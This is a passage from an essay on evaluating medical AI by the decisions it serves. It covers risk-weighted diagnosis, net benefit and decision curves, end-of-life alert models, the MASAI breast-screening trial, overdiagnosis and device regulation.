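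Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the lethal condition, a chatbot that named that condition every time would score only 10%. But it would save 45 lives if people acted on its answer, because hospital treatment raises a sick person's chance of survival by 45 percentage points. At a 10% probability of illness, staying at home is the better choice only if an unnecessary hospital visit is at least as bad as a 5% risk of death (900 × 5% = 100 × 45%), and few people would consider losing an afternoon that bad.

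Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use "hardening" to mean replacing a set of probabilities with the most likely label. They distinguish two errors it causes, discarding the probabilities of the other diagnoses and assigning the patient the risk of people known to have the most likely one. In the invented group, nobody dies of a pulled muscle, but 5% of the people the chatbot labels as having one will die if they stay at home.

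To avoid both errors, Humpherys and Jones calculate the patient's risk as a weighted average:

risk = sum, over all diagnoses, of (probability of the diagnosis × risk of the outcome with that diagnosis)

The main example is a patient with chest discomfort. The most likely cause is acid reflux or a similar complaint (52%), followed by muscle pain (18%), acute coronary syndrome (18%), a clot in the lungs (8%) and a tear in the aorta (4%). The example assumes a 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest of 0.1% for each of the first two causes, 15% for acute coronary syndrome, 10% for a clot and 50% for a tear. The patient's average risk, weighted by the probability of each cause, is 5.57%, more than fifty times the 0.1% that someone would assume from the label "reflux".

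They apply the same numbers to an insurer that pays for a scan if the risk is at least 2%. The insurer would approve the scan using the weighted average but refuse if it saw only a diagnosis code for reflux. It would also refuse if its rule required a serious cause to be more likely than not, because the probabilities of the three serious causes add up to only 30%.

Humpherys and Jones stress that all their clinical examples are hypothetical. They establish a mathematical point and don't show that reporting probabilities would help patients. The formula also assumes that once the diagnosis is known, nothing else about the patient affects the risk. This assumption would fail if a lung clot were more dangerous for a frail 80-year-old than for a healthy 30-year-old.

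As in the pneumonia project, the risks in the chest-pain example are for patients who receive usual care. Humpherys and Jones note that these risks apply only as long as the AI's output doesn't change that care, so even the corrected figure of 5.57% is not the risk for a patient who stays at home.

This criticism applies to chatbots as well as to software that exports a code. Chatbots seldom give a single diagnosis, but a user can reduce several to one by remembering "pulled muscle" and forgetting the alternative further down. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested more conditions than participants kept. Listing every dangerous possibility would not solve this problem. If one person in 1,000 had the lethal condition, sending all 1,000 to hospital would prevent less than one death on average, and repeated warnings could cause alert fatigue. A more useful reply would state the action as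 well as the diagnosis: "This is probably a pulled muscle, but you need to go to hospital today to rule out something dangerous."

### Simulated patients and physician-written criteria

Some newer evaluations replace the exam question with a conversation in which a language model simulates the patient. This is cheaper than recruiting people and puts nobody at risk. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios and compared the results with those of their human participants.

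The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. They also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at choosing an action only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult, and their success at naming conditions did not predict it at all. MedQA scores predicted people's performance no better. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of their users succeeded in the matching scenario.

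Simulations can still test history-taking, which exam questions don't test. In some of Hua and colleagues' tests, the simulated patient answered only what the chatbot asked, so a chatbot that didn't ask about insulin would get no information about it. *ELICITED* (2026) gives every model the same simulated patient and records what the model asks and what information it obtains. But a simulated patient that reads every word and answers accurately can't show whether a frightened person would do the same.

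HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores a model's reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. A reply might earn credit for recommending emergency care or asking about a missing detail. These criteria assess advice better than a single diagnostic label does. However, they measure what physicians think a good reply contains, not what a patient does after reading it.

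Completeness and clarity may conflict. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible because each added caveat makes a reply longer as well as more complete. When Hua and colleagues sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT, the reply began with likely causes and home care, followed by warning signs, and included a question about major medical conditions only near the end. The reply could get credit on a checklist for both the warnings and the question, even if the patient had stopped reading at the home-care advice.

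User opinions are another partial measure of a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked questions first over the model it was built from, and found it more helpful. This suggests that users will tolerate an interview, which removes one practical objection to the approach that worked in the Fitbit study, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions afterwards.

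Each of these tests measures something that exam questions omit, but a developer who optimised for one could still neglect the others. A model could learn to ask simulated patients excellent questions and then give advice that is hard to find in its reply, or meet every physician's criterion in a reply that few people finish. The Oxford trial came closer to measuring patients' decisions by asking people what they would do, but it too relied on a proxy, because it compared their answers with the service doctors had chosen for an imaginary illness. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes plans for a randomised study in real consultations. If the investigators record only whether the AI's diagnosis agrees with the doctor's, they will repeat the old test in a more realistic setting. They would learn more by also recording what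 patients did next and how they fared.

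## Specifying and testing a clinical system for the decision it serves

Investigators can't decide what a trial should record until they know which decision the system is supposed to improve, and developers often don't specify one. Markowetz (2024), in *All models are wrong and yours are useless*, complains that almost no published clinical prediction models ever help a patient, and he includes his own work. His laboratory helped to define subtypes of colon, breast and pancreatic cancer. Other researchers cited the papers, but he sees little sign that doctors use the subtypes. He thinks this is because the subtypes indicate who is likely to live longer but not which treatment to give. The question of whether the tool addresses a clear clinical decision appears three times in his checklist for new models.

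### Writing the specification

A team can answer that question by writing a specification before it chooses a label. This is a sketch of one for the pneumonia model:

| Item | For the pneumonia model | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and who makes it | The emergency doctor and the patient choose where to treat the pneumonia, on the day the patient arrives | Clinicians |
| The available actions | Home with a follow-up call, an ordinary ward, or intensive care | Clinicians and hospital managers |
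| The outcome under each action | Risk of death and time to recovery at home, on the ward and in intensive care | Data, preferably from trials, on outcomes that patients help to choose |
| Whose utilities count | The patient's, and other patients' too when beds are short | Patients, and the public where beds are scarce |
| The threshold | How much extra risk at home justifies admission | Arithmetic, from the effects and the utilities |
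| When to stay silent | When the doctor has already decided to admit, or when too few similar patients have been treated at home | Clinicians and data |

The order matters because each answer limits the next. If a team lists "home" as an action, it has to estimate what would happen to patients there. When filling in the third row, the team would therefore probably notice, before training anything, that the Pittsburgh records covered only inpatients.

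Records can supply the outcomes and some of the reasons for silence, but little else. Statistics alone can't determine the best risk threshold for treatment, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (Piovani, Sokou and colleagues, 2023), though clinicians often ask for the "optimal" one when a new model appears. In the paper's example, two oncologists use the same model to decide which women need chemotherapy and radiotherapy after surgery for endometrial cancer. One would treat a woman with a 5% risk that the cancer will spread, and so accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The other worries more about side effects and would treat only once the risk reaches 50%, accepting one unnecessary treatment for each necessary one.

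When one policy applies to a whole population, the public can help set its limits. Researchers can use past mammograms to estimate how many recalls for further tests an AI program would cause, but not to determine how many are acceptable. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, aims to show that AI reading leads to no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women screened. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the researchers chose that limit in consultation with patient and public representatives.

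Developers can easily forget to specify when a system should give no advice, because a model will produce a number for any patient. In the invented pneumonia example, the records could show only that asthmatic patients' risk without intensive care was between 7% and 92.5%. If the threshold for admission were 10%, the risk could be on either side of it, so the system should not give advice. But a doctor who is used to warnings may be reassured when none appears. Developers should therefore also specify what the doctor sees instead, such as a note that hospitals have almost always admitted patients like this one.

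Markowetz's example of success is Predict Breast, which estimates how different treatments after surgery for early breast cancer might improve survival. It uses information that nearly every doctor has, and doctors had used it 2.5 million times. It fits the third row of the table well because it compares outcomes under different actions. However, Markowetz judges models largely by whether doctors use them. A model must be used to benefit patients, but use doesn't demonstrate a benefit. For example, hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic Sepsis Model, which didn't show that it helped patients.

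### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a team has a threshold, it can use existing records to score the decisions a model would lead to. *Net benefit* does this by counting true positives (patients the model flags who have the event) and subtracting false positives (patients it flags who don't):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold. The last factor, p/(1 − p), equals H/B, the ratio of harm to benefit, which follows from the threshold formula at the start, p = H/(H + B). It converts each false positive into a fraction of a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, the fraction is one ninth, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful treatment.

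Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have an event and the threshold is 10%:

| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| False positives | 270 | 45 | 0 |
| Correct classifications | 71% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Net benefit | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0 |

Model A's net benefit is 80/1,000 − (270/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. This is equivalent to finding 50 patients who need treatment among the 1,000, with no false alarms. Model B is right more often but has half the net benefit. Flagging nobody is right most often, but its net benefit is zero.

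A *decision curve* plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, because people disagree about the right one. Vickers and colleagues introduced the method in 2006. The graph also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, since a model that can't beat both of these isn't worth using. If models A and B give only a yes or no, their net benefits change with the threshold as follows:

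| Threshold | Treat everyone | Model A | Model B | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.200 | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.800 | −0.190 | −0.015 | 0 |

Treating everyone is best below a threshold of about 3%, when the treatment does so little harm that it is worth giving to everyone to avoid missing a patient who needs it. Model A is best from there to about 18%, and model B from 18% to 40%. Above 40%, treating no one is best. Most real models give a probability, so the number of patients they flag also changes with the threshold. Researchers therefore recount the true and false positives at each point on the curve.

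Net benefit also penalises poor calibration, which the AUC doesn't measure. Piovani and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by five. The AUC doesn't change, but a patient with a 20% risk appears to have a 4% risk and would not be treated at a 5% threshold. On a decision curve, that patient no longer counts as a true positive.

### Alerts for end-of-life discussions

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life*, applied this kind of analysis to a system before it went into use. Two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec, wanted more doctors to discuss goals of care, including resuscitation, with patients nearing death. The proposed system would alert doctors when a model predicted a high risk of dying within a year. The researchers tested four models on the records of 22,034 hospital stays,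 3,773 of them by patients who died within a year of admission. Doctors had recorded a resuscitation decision in 69% of those 3,773 stays without any alert.

An ordinary decision curve assumes that nothing happens unless the model flags the patient. Taseen and Ethier instead assumed that doctors would continue to have the discussions they were already having, so they counted an alert as beneficial only if it prompted a new one. Doctors had previously recorded decisions in 2,599 stays by patients who died within the year and in 5,049 stays by patients who did not. From this, Taseen and Ethier inferred that doctors considered the harm of an unneeded discussion to be about half (0.515) the benefit of a needed one.

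Each model flagged the 10% of stays with the highest predicted risk. Two of the models had almost the same C-statistic, which is another name for the AUC here:

| | Model with 12 predictors | Model with 9 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| New discussions with patients in their last year | about 260 | about 205 |
| New discussions with other patients | about 420 | about 445 |
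| Net benefit compared with usual care | +0.0020 | −0.0011 |

Over the year, the 12-predictor model would have had the same net benefit as 44 extra needed discussions with no unneeded ones, a number derived from the study's published benefit and harm figures. The 9-predictor model would have done slightly worse than no alerts.

The difference between the two hospitals was larger. The simplest model had a C-statistic of 0.77 at both, but one additional useful discussion took 8.8 alerts at one hospital and 114 at the other. At the second hospital, only 4 of the model's 456 alerts identified a patient in the last year of life whose wishes nobody had recorded, because doctors there already recorded patients' wishes more often. As with the sepsis alerts, the model's value depended on what staff would have done without it.

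The results come from simulations that assume every alert leads to a discussion, which busy doctors would not achieve. They also depend on the penalty assigned to an unneeded discussion. If that penalty were 0.45 instead of 0.515, the 9-predictor model would beat usual care too. Taseen and Ethier suggest that doctors may set the penalty too high, and that patients have little to lose from such a conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that models with similar C-statistics can differ in clinical value, but weaker evidence that this hospital should reject the 9-predictor model.

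### What net benefit assumes

The formula gives every true positive the same value, so it doesn't estimate whether treatment works. Suppose the treatment can't prevent any of the 80 events that model A finds, but would prevent all 30 that model B finds. The net benefit would still be 0.050 for A and 0.025 for B, although A would help nobody. The radiotherapy case had the same structure. Any fault in the labels also affects net benefit. If the label is high cost, flagging an expensive patient counts as a success whether or not that patient is ill.

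Each point on the curve also applies one trade-off to everybody. The two patients described at the start, whose thresholds were 10% and 25%, would be treated as if they shared the same threshold. For a decision that depends heavily on the patient's values, researchers would need to record those values and apply each patient's own threshold. Piovani and colleagues add that a decision curve can't replace testing on patients from elsewhere, or a full decision analysis that includes costs. The curve's main use is to reject unpromising models before anyone pays for an *impact trial*, which compares patients' outcomes with and without the system.

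### Breast screening: one trial, several measures of success

Breast screening has some of the best trial evidence for any medical AI. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Developers first test their software on stored mammograms to see whether it flags the women whose biopsies showed cancer. A good score shows that the software agrees with the recorded diagnoses, but not how radiologists will respond to it or whether the women screened will be better off.

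The MASAI trial tested the software in use. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on 105,934 women who attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned half of them to ordinary double reading. For the other half, the software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or more. Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

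| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screens | 82 | 93 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cancers that would never have caused harm | Unknown | Unknown |

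The results in the first four rows are impressive. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier safety check on the first 80,033 women. At that point, the difference in detection just missed statistical significance, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not fallen.

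*Interval cancers*, diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next one due, are a harder test of AI-supported screening. They tend to be more aggressive, and a programme that catches dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it succeeded.

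The trial found 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. There were also fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive. The trial gives strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save radiologists' time without a large increase in interval cancers, and weaker evidence that doing so will reduce them.

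Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The researchers calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers (338 out of 420 for the 80.5% figure). Finding a harmless cancer therefore raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

AI reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which left it with 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to develop the disease. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that would have appeared at a later screen, in which case finding them early could save lives. The rest are *overdiagnosis*, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit, yet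 her case counts as a success because the biopsy did show cancer.

Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that finding many more indolent cancers would add to this harm. They found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The pattern is reassuring, but in situ cancers of all grades rose by about half (from 45 to 68), compared with a quarter for invasive cancers. Grade and size are also only proxies for how a tumour would have behaved if left alone, which nobody can observe once a surgeon removes it.

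### Deaths and overdiagnosis

Even for ordinary screening, people disagree about how the harms compare with the benefits. An opinion article in the New Statesman (2025) says that for every 1,000 women screened for a decade, one avoids dying of breast cancer and three are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. It concludes that the British programme does net harm. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a study by Blyuss and colleagues, who estimate overdiagnosis at 3.7% of the cancers found by screening and describe it as modest at worst. The article also gives this estimate as three women in 1,000, the same figure as in the New Statesman article. The two estimates may cover different periods, so the match could be a coincidence, but part of the disagreement seems to be about how much a given rate of overdiagnosis matters.

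With one death avoided for every three overdiagnoses, screening does more good than harm (leaving out false alarms) if an unnecessary diagnosis and its treatment are less than a third as bad as dying of breast cancer. Many women, but not all, would accept that exchange. AI reading leaves the ratio unchanged if it increases both numbers by the same proportion, but worsens it if it mainly adds overdiagnoses. The MASAI results can't yet show which is happening.

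Measuring deaths would take a much larger and longer study. If AI made screening a fifth more effective, it would prevent one further death for every 5,000 women screened over a decade, or about 11 deaths in a group the size of MASAI's. Chance differences between the groups would probably hide an effect that small. The comparison may also become impossible. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI reading, so women in the standard group may have their next screen read with AI.

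Using the software on the standard group's later mammograms would also make overdiagnosis harder to measure. If AI reading merely finds cancers earlier, the standard group's total should normally catch up at later screens, whereas an excess of harmless cancers in the AI group would persist. But if the software reads both groups' mammograms, the standard group could catch up by acquiring the same overdiagnoses.

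EDITH should answer some of these questions. The trial is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, and compares ordinary double reading with two uses of AI: looking for cancers the radiologist may have missed, and sorting mammograms before they are read, as in MASAI. Recruitment has started in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The main measures are cancers found and women recalled, with interval cancers and results at the next screen to follow. The registry entry doesn't list deaths as an outcome. EDITH could therefore succeed on its main measures by finding more cancers that didn't need treatment, although the later results and the recorded size, type and grade of the tumours would give some indication of this.

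MASAI used one software version and mammography machines from one manufacturer, and it didn't record race or ethnicity, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* notes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women with a similar increase in detection, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000, so the gain is probably not limited to southern Sweden. Topol, who argues for using AI on all mammograms, points out that the saving in work may not transfer to the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each one. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance from* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) sets out a protocol for an American trial, which will again compare detection and recall rates.

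### What guidance and device rules require

TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting checklist for prediction models, covers the model's purpose, its intended users and its place in the patient's care, and includes clinical utility among the kinds of performance researchers can report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the early stage at which a small number of clinicians first use an AI system with real patients. Its items include how the system is meant to affect patients, how clinicians used its advice and what errors occurred. Following these checklists would expose many vague formalisations, but they govern only reporting, so a team could follow them perfectly while describing a system that helps nobody.

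Regulators, who decide whether a company may sell a system, also start from its intended use. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. For software that reads scans, the company may only need to test its accuracy on stored images, or test how doctors read scans with and without it. Some decision-support software doesn't count as a device because it meets several conditions, including that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This relies on the professional noticing what is missing, and the experiments with explanations give little reason to expect that.

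The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers benefit more directly. A manufacturer must state the device's intended purpose, support its claims with a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, measured by outcomes that matter to patients. But these can include outcomes related to diagnosis, and improvements in patient management or public health also count as benefits. A company can therefore often meet the requirement by showing that its software diagnoses accurately, without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

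This may be sensible for a program that measures a bone or sharpens an image, but it is less adequate for one that decides who receives treatment, because the label may differ from what the patient needs. But requiring every device to prove that it lengthens survival would keep many useful ones off the market. A workable rule might require a trial where an error in the formalisation could withhold effective care or cause unnecessary treatment, and accept evidence of accuracy where a human can easily check and correct the output.

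### Whether trials are too slow

Software companies object that a trial takes years, while their products change every few months. The MASAI trial supports this objection. It enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results, for version 1.7.0 of the software, appeared in January 2026. A hospital buying the product now may get a different version. By the time the Oxford chatbot trial appeared in a journal, developers had replaced all three of the language models it used.

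Part of the delay is avoidable. The image archive in MASAI assigned women at random as their mammograms arrived, and women took part unless they opted out, so the trial enrolled more than 100,000 in 20 months. EDITH will similarly randomise whole clinic days. Such trials can keep pace with changes in software when outcomes come quickly. The kidney-alert trial followed patients for 14 days, and a sepsis trial can measure the time to antibiotics in hours.

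The rest of the delay comes from the disease, because no study design can show within two years whether a small tumour would have killed a woman in fifteen years. Skipping the trial wouldn't produce the answer sooner, and if every clinic adopted the software at once, there would be no comparison group from which to learn it.

An update doesn't always require a new trial. If the old and new versions of a program give different results on only 200 of 100,000 stored mammograms, the evidence from the old trial still applies to nearly everyone, and specialists can examine the 200 individually. If the versions differ on 5,000, or the update changes who gets a second reading, the old result is a poor guide to the new product. The FDA already lets companies agree with it in advance on which changes they will make and how they will test them. If those tests only compare outputs with labels, they can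 catch a loss of accuracy but not a rise in overdiagnosis.

Hospitals could also continue a small comparison after adoption, for instance by using the previous version on one in every ten clinic days, chosen at random. This would cost little and would show how each update changes recalls, treatment and, eventually, interval cancers. Monitoring accuracy alone would not show these effects, and it would have been misleading in the radiotherapy example.

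The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the buyer wants the system to do. A screening service that is short of radiologists has good evidence for adopting AI reading now, because MASAI measured the reduction in workload directly and set a limit on the increase in interval cancers. A service that wants to prevent more deaths would be relying on a plausible guess, and should collect the evidence while it can still compare women screened with and without AI.
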